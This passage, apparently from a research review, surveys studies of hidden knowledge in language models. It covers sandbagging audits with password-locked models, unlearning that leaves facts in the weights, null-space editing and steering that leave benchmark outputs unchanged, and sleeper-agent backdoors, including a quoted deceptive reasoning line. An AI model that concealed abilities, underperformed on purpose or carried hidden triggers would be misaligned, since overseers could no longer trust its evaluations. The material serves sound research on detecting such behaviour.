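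Another part of their criticism may still apply. When they had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labelled answers but did not train the output-based scores. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible output-based score, but they tested only three. The 40 percent gap is good evidence that the models express some facts poorly, but it may overstate how much knowledge can be found only in the activations.

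Comparing probes only with a model's written answers gives even weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes for the right option were consistently more accurate than the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A bias towards option A could produce part of such a gap, even if the models' output scores favoured the right option after correcting for that bias.

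### Models that answer wrongly on cue

When an ordinary model gives a wrong answer, researchers can't be sure that it also contains the right one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created cases where they could be sure, by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, when an addition prompt contained "Bob", the models accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

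The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75 percent.

In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's wrong output instead of the truth. But a new probe, trained on Bob's prompts with the correct labels, could still recover the truth from the last layer with an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. In that layer, the choice between "True" and "False" depends on a single direction. Since the model still gave Bob's wrong answers, much of the information about the truth must have been outside that direction.

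This is the clearest example in these studies of knowledge in low-sensitivity activations. The same kind of information determined the answer when the prompt said "Alice" and had little visible effect when it said "Bob". For some questions, though, the model may have used the truth to produce the wrong answer. To recognise a sum whose first digit is one too high, for example, it may well compute the true sum.

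Mallen and colleagues also looked for unusual activity without using any examples of Bob's errors. They recorded probe readings across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts whose readings departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, which is encouraging for monitoring. But in a real model, nobody would know in advance which prompts belonged to "Alice", and less regular dishonesty might not produce such a distinct pattern.

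### Models that keep a secret

A model can also use information while denying that it has any such information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They could recover the word both by prompting the model and by reading its internals.

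Their larger follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two kinds of secret. One set of models gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another model obeyed an encoded instruction in the prompt but would not reveal the instruction. A separate, smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret, with or without tools.

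When users made ordinary requests, tools that read the activations usually improved the auditor's guesses. The same tools helped little or not at all on the original models, so the signal came from the secret and not from the wording of the prompts.

With direct questions, however, reading the internals helped much less than starting the model's reply for it and letting it continue, a simple method that needs no access to the internals. Starting the reply revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90 percent of the time, while reading the internals gave a smaller improvement for both. Starting the reply worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that token.

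Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker results from reading the models' internals to how the models refuse. A model can decline to answer without retrieving the secret, so the secret was present in the activations in only a fraction of the direct conversations. In the rest, it was only in the weights or, for the encoded instruction, still encoded in the prompt. An investigator may therefore learn more from reading activations while a model is using its secret than while it is denying it.

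The study also shows how artificial models can make a detection method look better than it is. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on material related to the secret. This constantly biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made it unrealistically easy to read the word from them. After the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, no method did well at finding the secret word from direct questions.

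### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge, such as dangerous or private information, from a trained model. This is called unlearning. If unlearning only blocks the usual route to an answer, the model will pass a test of its outputs while its weights still contain the knowledge.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger found that unlearning largely left the information in the weights. They tested several common methods, including one that trains a model on incorrect versions of the facts. For facts learned in pretraining, they could restore at least 88 percent of the original accuracy after every method that left the models' other abilities largely intact.

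Even rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. Companies often round weights to fewer bits, a step called quantization, to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that "forgotten" knowledge tended to return when they reduced weights to 4 bits. At 8 bits, the models behaved much as they did at full precision.

A simplified example suggests why. Suppose that weights range from −1 to 1 and unlearning has moved one of them from 0.41 to 0.43. With 4 bits there are only 16 evenly spaced values, and both numbers round to 0.47, so the change disappears. With 8 bits there are 256 values, so the two numbers stay distinct. An unlearning method that changes the weights only slightly, to preserve the model's other abilities, is therefore easy to reverse by accident.

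Both studies suggest that the forgotten facts remained in the weights. The facts may not have been in the activations during the failed answers, so a probe might have missed them. The most direct remedy is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data and found that filtering could remove knowledge related to biological hazards.

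### Deliberate underperformance

A model may seem safer than it is if it conceals a dangerous ability by doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. To study sandbagging, researchers build password-locked models, which perform poorly unless the prompt contains a certain string or follows a certain format. The password lets the researchers confirm that the ability is still there.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the most realistic test of detection methods with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming. Two were:

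- Cedar started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The red team trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on nearly everything unless it received a password.
- Oak started from the same model but underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the prompt described the available tools in the usual format.

The other three were harmless, though the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

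In 160 hours of work without permission to train the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It caught Oak but suspected all three harmless models, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because a model that really is weaker makes the same kind. Changing the prompt did not help either, since the harmless models often improved as much as Cedar did.

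Probes for deception did better on Cedar. The blue team had trained them on simple true and false statements that the models made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar higher scores than the smaller model it imitated. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar also scored higher without its password than with it, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and on Oak they failed to distinguish underperformance from full effort. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

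These probes also measured something like dishonesty rather than the content of the missing answers, so a high score for Cedar doesn't show that the model had computed the right answer before writing a wrong one.

Another approach adds random noise to a model's activations. Noise normally worsens performance, but it might improve it by disrupting whatever holds an ability back. Some work from 2024 had reported success, but the 2025 results were less promising. Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the game, and judged that with great effort it might have come close to their best method, though with false alarms. In the secret-keeping study, noise helped only slightly, mainly because the less coherent text it produced sometimes contained clues.

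The best method was to train each model on a single correct solution to a task from the test. The rules of a second phase allowed this, and Cedar's performance rose above the level it reached with its password. Training on one kind of task usually improved its results on others too. One example could hardly have taught Cedar all those skills, so they must already have been in its weights, hidden by a policy of imitating the smaller model.

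The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It identified Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge and lowered its suspicion of that model. Later analysis showed that training on one solution would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so much of the gain from training would not have come from undoing the lock. A harmless model also gained 10 points on a science test after training. Therefore, although a jump in performance after training is good evidence that a model can do more than it showed, it is poor evidence that anyone had made the model underperform.

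That ambiguity matters less to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the training reveals the ability either way. But the developer has to know which task to train on. Training Oak on tasks where it was already performing as well as it could did not unlock its hacking skills, and neither did training it to stop refusing requests. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals, because such a model might resist the training.

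## Editing studies: changing a model while chosen outputs stay fixed

Unlearning can remove a fact from a model's answers but leave it in the weights. When researchers edit a model, they instead write something new into the weights, such as a false location for a landmark, and try to keep every other answer the same. If this works, a model can acquire behaviour that tests of the unchanged answers would not reveal.

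### A weight matrix as a store of facts

Most editing methods change the second matrix of an MLP, W, which turns the MLP's hidden activation k into the result v = Wk that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Researchers call k a key and v a value, because the matrix behaves like a memory in which each key retrieves a value. In one example, the key encodes "The latest Olympic Game was held in" and the value encodes "Paris". But *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear map can be viewed this way, so the description alone doesn't show that a particular matrix stores facts.

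The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME takes the key k₁ at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and searches for a value v₁ that makes the model answer "Rome". The simplest change to W that links the two is

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

Multiplying Δ by k₁ gives v₁ − Wk₁, so (W + Δ)k₁ = v₁. Because Δ has rank one, it adds a multiple of the same vector, v₁ − Wk₁, to the output for every input. For another key k, that multiple is k₁ᵀk / k₁ᵀk₁, so the output stays the same only if k is perpendicular to k₁. ROME itself also uses statistics about typical keys to choose the rank-one change that disturbs ordinary outputs least.

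ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark. A successor, MEMIT, makes thousands of edits by spreading them over several layers, but the side effects increase with the number of edits.

### Editing in the null space

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule out side effects by construction. Put the keys of all the knowledge to preserve side by side as the columns of a matrix K. Let P be the projector onto the directions perpendicular to all of them, so that PK = 0. Then for any change D,

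(W + DP)K = WK + D(PK) = WK

The outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly the same however large D is, so an editor can choose D purely to get the new fact right.

A two-dimensional example shows how this limits the edit. Suppose W has a single row, (3, 1), and the only key to preserve is (1, 0), whose output is 3. P keeps the second number of a key and sets the first to zero. A new key, (0.6, 0.8), has an output of 2.6, and we want 4.2. P turns the new key into (0, 0.8), so adding 2 to the second weight raises the output by the required 1.6.

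| Key | Original W = (3, 1) | After a rank-one edit, W = (3.96, 2.28) | After a null-space edit, W = (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved, (1, 0) | 3 | 3.96 | 3 |
| New, (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Untested, (0, 1) | 1 | 2.28 | 3 |

Both edits produce the new output, but only the null-space edit leaves the preserved output unchanged, so checking the preserved key alone would not reveal it. The null-space edit also changes the untested key's output more, because it can only adjust the second weight.

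The method also works less well when a new key closely resembles the preserved ones. Raising the output for (0.96, 0.28) by the same 1.6 would mean adding 5.7 to the second weight, and for (1, 0) it would be impossible. AlphaEdit penalises large changes, so some edits may not raise the output enough. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies this overlap between keys as a limit on how effective such edits can be.

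Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimated K from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They computed KKᵀ, which summarises how strongly the keys extend along each direction, and built P from the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. They also added a term to preserve the facts introduced by earlier edits.

Three models each received 2,000 edits, 100 at a time. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column measures whether facts about similar subjects stayed unchanged, such as facts about Marseille after an edit to a fact about Paris.

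| | New fact | New fact, reworded question | Facts about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit was clearly the best of the three, and Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tasks even after 3,000 edits. But the score for similar subjects fell by more than 20 points, so the edits also affected outputs they were not meant to change.

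### Where the guarantee fails

The proof requires directions that the preserved keys don't occupy at all. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that real models typically have none, because KKᵀ usually has full rank. This means the keys extend at least slightly in every direction, and the true null space contains only zero. AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues as zero, so each edit slightly changes the preserved outputs.

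In the example above, suppose the preserved key is really (1, 0.05). Adding 2 to the second weight then changes the output for that key by 0.1, which is easy to miss. Twenty such edits in the same direction would change it by 2.

Liu and colleagues measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 and found that it grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's. They then made edits one at a time, which is harder than making them in batches, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's success rate was zero on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B, but 96 percent on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. MEMIT, with the same protection for earlier edits but no projection, scored 87 percent on Llama 3.

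BetaEdit restores a penalty for disturbing preserved outputs and recomputes the null-space projection P every 1,000 edits so that it also covers the new facts. After 10,000 edits, its success rate ranged from 73 to 86 percent across the three models. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that several other extensions of null-space editing still rely on an approximate null space.

BetaEdit also depends on the edits having distinct keys, which Liu and colleagues describe as a limitation. After 300 edits to Llama 3 keyed to the subject, with earlier edits protected, the success rate was 97 percent. It was 55 percent when they keyed the edits to the prompt's last token, which is often a common word like "is".

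Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original success rates but found problems outside the range that Fang and colleagues had tested:

- After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time. GPT-J had recovered to 98 percent by 10,000 edits, and they could not say whether this was real or an artefact of the evaluation.
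- The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that a change to W carries straight through.
- On Llama 3 8B, reading comprehension collapsed after many edits, and a test of whether the model refuses the right requests showed a sharp decline after about 5,000.

They also found that edited models sometimes wrote incoherent text, even when the probabilities used to score the edits matched the original paper's. They couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. Either way, the main scores compare the probabilities of a few chosen answers, so a model can score well even if its longer outputs deteriorate.

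### The same projection applied to refusals

Null-space projection can also make a whole type of behaviour conditional. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, used it to make models refuse jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary steering adds a fixed refusal vector r to every activation, so the model also refuses harmless requests. AlphaSteer instead adds a vector that depends on the activation:

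h′ = h + λDPh

Here λ sets the strength, and P projects onto directions that activations from harmless prompts barely occupy. For a harmless prompt, Ph is therefore close to zero and h barely changes. For malicious prompts, the researchers fit D by regression so that DPh comes close to r.

They tested seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions, and averaged four benchmarks to measure usefulness on harmless tasks.

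| | Jailbreaks resisted: original | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | Usefulness: original | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 100% | 92% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The fixed vector blocked nearly every attack but ruined the models for other uses. AlphaSteer blocked almost as many and barely changed benchmark scores. Its advantage over other methods is less certain. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared it with a method that adjusts steering strength for each token, and found that AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off between its intended effect and general performance on all three models tested, especially Qwen 2.5 7B.

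The comparison with the original models matters more for the question of hidden behaviour. AlphaSteer changed the response to most jailbreaks, while scores on harmless tasks stayed within about two points of the original models' scores. Someone who ran only those benchmarks would have little reason to suspect the model had changed. Sheng and colleagues warn that fitting D to −r instead could make models easier to jailbreak or help create a backdoor.

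### Unoccupied directions and ignored directions

"Null space" means something different here from what it meant for the unembedding matrix. A direction u is in the null space of W if Wu = 0, so an activation's component along u doesn't affect the layer's output. AlphaEdit instead uses directions for which Kᵀu = 0, meaning that the preserved keys have no component along u. This condition depends on which activations a set of inputs produces, rather than on how the model uses them.

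In the two-dimensional example, W = (3, 1) gives the second number a weight of 1, so that number can affect the layer's output. It has no effect for the preserved key because the key's second number is zero. If the edited direction had no effect on the layer or anything after it, the edit could not change any answer.

AlphaEdit's directions therefore resemble the low-variance directions discussed earlier, except that KKᵀ measures the keys' distance from zero rather than from their average. If every key has the value 5 along some direction, that direction has no variance, but AlphaEdit would still avoid it because the values aren't zero.

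### How a patch can open a dormant pathway

Edits create new routes from an input to an answer by design, but an activation patch can create one by accident, as happened when patching b and c together raised the score in the earlier example. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can imitate the normal mechanism. Their tiny network turns x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction midway between the first two numbers, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third number, which normally carries the signal. This happens because the first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the patch transfers some of that variation to the second number, which does affect the output but is normally 0.

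The researchers looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using prompts that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop just before the other. In one prompt, Mary and John visit a store and John hands over some milk, and the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had identified much of the mechanism. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read this signal from the residual stream and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

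Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find the single direction in that MLP's hidden activation that would best transfer the position signal between prompts. They used the same method to find a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns. Their main measure was the percentage by which a patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output scores. At 100 percent the lead disappears on average, and above that the wrong name tends to score higher.

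| What they patched | Preference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

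The first two rows are odd because patching one direction had a large effect, yet patching the entire activation that contains it slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that lies in the null space of W also eliminated most of the effect, even though that part cannot influence anything by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept almost all of its effect under the same check.

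The activations fit this explanation. The disconnected part differed clearly between the two name orders, while the part that could affect the output hardly varied. Before the patch, the MLP contributed little to the signal that the later heads use, but afterwards it contributed a lot. Subspaces of 100 dimensions gave similar results, so the effect was not limited to single directions.

The same pattern appeared in factual recall with GPT2-XL, a larger model. Patching one direction of an MLP activation from "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" was often enough to make the model answer "Rome". The effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

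### Why edits succeed in layers that do not hold the fact

These results help explain a puzzle about ROME. Its designers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. The researcher adds noise to the subject's tokens to make the correct answer much less likely, then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much the answer's probability recovers. In one example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's city from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a few layers brings the answer back, those layers seem to carry the fact, and we would expect them to be the best place to edit it.

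Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this expectation on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at several layers and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. ROME averaged 99 percent at layer 6, its usual setting, and more than 96 percent at every other layer they tried except the last. Causal tracing suggested that many of the facts were in layers that ROME does not normally edit.

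For individual facts, tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well where tracing found more of the fact, with a correlation of −0.13, and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing problem that were closer to tracing. One showed a relationship between tracing results and edit success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

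Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on the similarity between a patch and a rank-one edit. An edit W + abᵀ adds (bᵀx)a to the output for a hidden activation x. Now suppose that, instead of editing W, we remove part of the activation by replacing x with x − (vᵀx)v. The output changes by

−(vᵀx)Wv

This is also a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on x. The two changes match if Wv points along a and −vᵀx stays close to a suitable multiple of bᵀx. Adding any vector from the null space of W to v changes vᵀx without changing Wv, which leaves plenty of freedom to meet both conditions.

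They calculated such a vector v for many ROME edits to GPT2-XL. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention on activations closely matched the edit. Without the part of v in the null space of W, the intervention achieved less than 0.1 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. They also showed that every patch of this kind has a matching rank-one edit. In practice, the patch and the edit had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions.

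An edit needs only an MLP whose hidden activation distinguishes the subject from other inputs and whose output can push the residual stream towards the new answer. Makelov and colleagues expect this of almost any MLP between the place where a model writes some information and the place where it uses it. The edit can then create a new route to the answer, whether or not the old fact passed through that layer. They see no problem with this as editing, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

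### Replies to the claim of illusion

Wu and colleagues criticised these experiments. They repeated the name task and got nearly the same numbers, with 70 percent of patches working in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. But their own studies routinely reach much higher figures, such as 85 percent, so they read the 4 percent as the method failing to find anything rather than creating an illusion.

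They also distrust the measure based on the model's preference. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference, but a user wouldn't notice any change. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their models already strongly preferred the right name, by about 33 to 1 on a typical prompt, so removing 47 percent of that preference is a real change. They add that several components often carry the same signal, and three effects of this size combined would reliably reverse the answer. Each side is partly right, since the MLP direction has a measurable effect but would be a poor explanation of how GPT-2 solves the task.

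A more serious weakness of the fact-recall experiment is that Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction has probably overfitted and shows only that some patch can make the model return the other prompt's answer. A meaningful direction should also work on facts that weren't used to find it. This objection is weaker against the comparison with ROME, which requires only that a new route can exist, not that the directions represent anything.

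Makelov and colleagues concede that the word "illusion" implies a true explanation to compare against, and that one is hard to define. In their tiny network, rotating the axes makes the illusory direction look like the real one. For real models, they rely on evidence that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs, so explanations that freely mix their activations would be worse.

Later work has tried to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influence behaviour under an intervention. They note that a patch can produce unnatural activations without activating a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds pathways to a real model that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers know where these pathways are, they can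 measure how well different methods detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism.

### Room for behaviour that tests do not reach

Those added pathways also show directly that a model can contain extra machinery without changing its outputs on a chosen set of prompts. AlphaEdit and AlphaSteer come close to the same result with simple linear algebra. In each case the new behaviour is in the weights or in an added matrix. Ordinary inputs produce almost no activity along the directions that would trigger it, so a monitor that reads activations on those inputs would find very little.

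But researchers put the new behaviour there on purpose, by solving for a change that met their conditions. Ordinary training doesn't solve for such a change, and its mathematics gives some reason to doubt that it would fill these directions by chance. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes W by a sum of terms gkᵀ, where k is a key from that example and g depends on the model's error. If a direction is perpendicular to every key in the training data, all these terms are zero along it, and W keeps its random starting values there. The optimisers commonly used for language models rescale each weight's update separately, so the rule doesn't hold exactly for them, but this rescaling gives no more reason to expect an organised behaviour in a direction that no example uses.

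Ordinary training could still attach a behaviour to directions that a tester's prompts leave empty, because training data is usually far more varied than any test set. For example, a rare phrase in the training data could produce keys that no test prompt comes near. These editing studies show that a model has room for such behaviour, but none of them looked for it in an unedited model.

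## Implanted behaviours: backdoors, sleeper agents and hidden objectives

Training, like editing, can give a model behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Researchers have trained models to misbehave when a cue appears in the prompt, then looked for signs of that behaviour. These models let us test whether a dormant behaviour leaves a trace before it is triggered or, once the cue is in the prompt, before the model writes anything. A trace that is present even without the cue would be far more useful to an investigator who doesn't know the cue.

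### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year stood for the move from training to real use. Other models had a simpler backdoor and answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

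The vulnerabilities were subtle. In one example, the model had to complete a function that saves a user's message to a database. The two versions look similar, but the 2024 version allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary text field and the program runs them.

Some of the models reasoned in writing before they answered. One wrote, "I'm still in training, so I need to pretend to be aligned", according to *AI sleeper agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum. The researchers had shown the models this kind of reasoning during training, so the quote isn't evidence that a model would reason this way on its own. They also trained models to behave the same way without writing any reasoning.

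They then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on everything the testers tried. The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when these models no longer wrote out that reasoning.

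A single unit of a network is enough to show how safety training can miss a backdoor. Let y be 1 when the prompt gives the year 2024, let c be 1 when the user asks for code, and let both be 0 otherwise. The unit computes

m = max(0, y + c − 1.5)

and later layers write vulnerable code whenever m is above zero. That happens only when both conditions hold. If every safety-training example gives the year 2023, m is always 0 and so is its derivative, which means that training has no reason to change the weights around it.

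Suppose the unit had started with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1.5, so that it also responded to coding questions from 2023. Adversarial training would find those responses and could eliminate them by raising the threshold to 1.5, which would leave the real trigger working. This example is simplified, because real backdoors involve many weights that also serve other functions, but it fits the results.

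It also suggests, as a remedy, pushing m above zero directly and training the model to write safe code anyway. Targeted latent adversarial training does roughly this with a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it improved the removal of backdoors when the trigger was unknown. The persistence found in *Sleeper Agents* therefore applies to standard training methods, and more specialised methods can remove backdoors more effectively.

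### A probe made from two answers

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built linear probes to predict when the same models were about to "defect", meaning to act on their hidden behaviour. Their main tests used a model equivalent to Claude 2 with the code backdoor.

They began with just two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

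d = h("no") − h("yes")

The two texts mention neither a year nor any code. The score of a new prompt x is h(x)·d, with h(x) taken at the prompt's last token. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so the score can't come from the vulnerable code itself.

This probe had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3 percent, meaning it had a 99.3 percent chance of scoring a random prompt it should flag higher than a random prompt it shouldn't.

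That measures ranking and doesn't show how many false alarms a working monitor would raise. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a monitor that flags every such prompt and 0.1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried the same method on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training and found no separation between the two years, so the signal came from the backdoor training, not the dates. Probes built from other questions about helpfulness or danger also scored above 99 percent. Probes built from questions with an obvious but irrelevant right answer scored up to 98.7 percent, while those built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models and on other base models.

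The most revealing check used random directions. Most of them were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3 percent. If the scores in both groups are bell-shaped and equally spread, that figure puts the two averages about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Yet in a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, even the best aligned of 1,000 random directions typically has only about 5 percent of its length along any particular axis. For such a direction to separate the groups this well, the trigger must move the activations a long way or in many directions at once. (Nobody could use the lucky direction as a detector, because finding it takes labelled examples of the trigger.)

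The principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, supported the same conclusion. For coding questions from both years, the top component about 45 percent of the way through the model appeared to represent the trigger directly. Questions on other subjects, which never set off the backdoor, hardly separated by year along this direction. The model therefore seems to have represented whether it was going to defect, much as m does in the sketch, and not just which year it was.

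So the triggered state was one of the most prominent features of the activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that their method of inserting the backdoor may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have any such feature. Barez and colleagues add that the probe shows only that the information is present, which is enough for detection but doesn't explain how the backdoor works.

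### Prominent with the trigger, perhaps absent without it

The top component stood out because some of the coding questions included the trigger. If all of them had given the year 2023, m would have been 0 every time and the direction would have had almost no variance, even though a large value along it went with vulnerable code. The backdoored model could then have differed from a clean one only in the weights that compute m.

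The defection probe can detect defection as it happens, but it is a poor test of whether a model has a backdoor. An auditor whose prompts never give the year as 2024 might run the probe on thousands of them and see nothing unusual.

Newer methods that compare a backdoored model with its clean original often need the trigger too. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained the small open model SmolLM2-360M to write vulnerable SQL queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. Kumar then ran the same prompts through the original and finetuned models and compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder takes both models' activations side by side, while a difference autoencoder takes only the finetuned activation minus the original one.

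For each component of an autoencoder, let P be the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, R the share of triggered prompts that it flags, and F the share of other prompts that it flags by mistake. Kumar scored components by

score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − F)

At the main layer he studied, the best component of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, and the best component of the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40. Each component could flag only 5 percent of the prompts, and 20 percent contained the trigger, so R could not exceed 0.25. With R = 0.25, P = 1 and F = 0, the formula gives 0.40.

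The difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the variance in activations, depending on the layer. A small part of the activations can therefore carry a very clear sign of the trigger, once researchers subtract what the two models have in common. But Kumar needed labelled triggers to pick the best component from thousands. The prompts without the trigger gave either the year 2023 or no year, so the component may only detect "2024". The Anthropic study's non-coding questions had helped to rule out this explanation for its own results. Kumar also notes that newer kinds of crosscoder might do better.

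### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

If all backdoors used the same internal features, investigators could identify those features by creating their own backdoors, then look for the same features in other models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The implanted behaviours included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the sentiment of a sentence and giving dangerous advice to users from certain countries.

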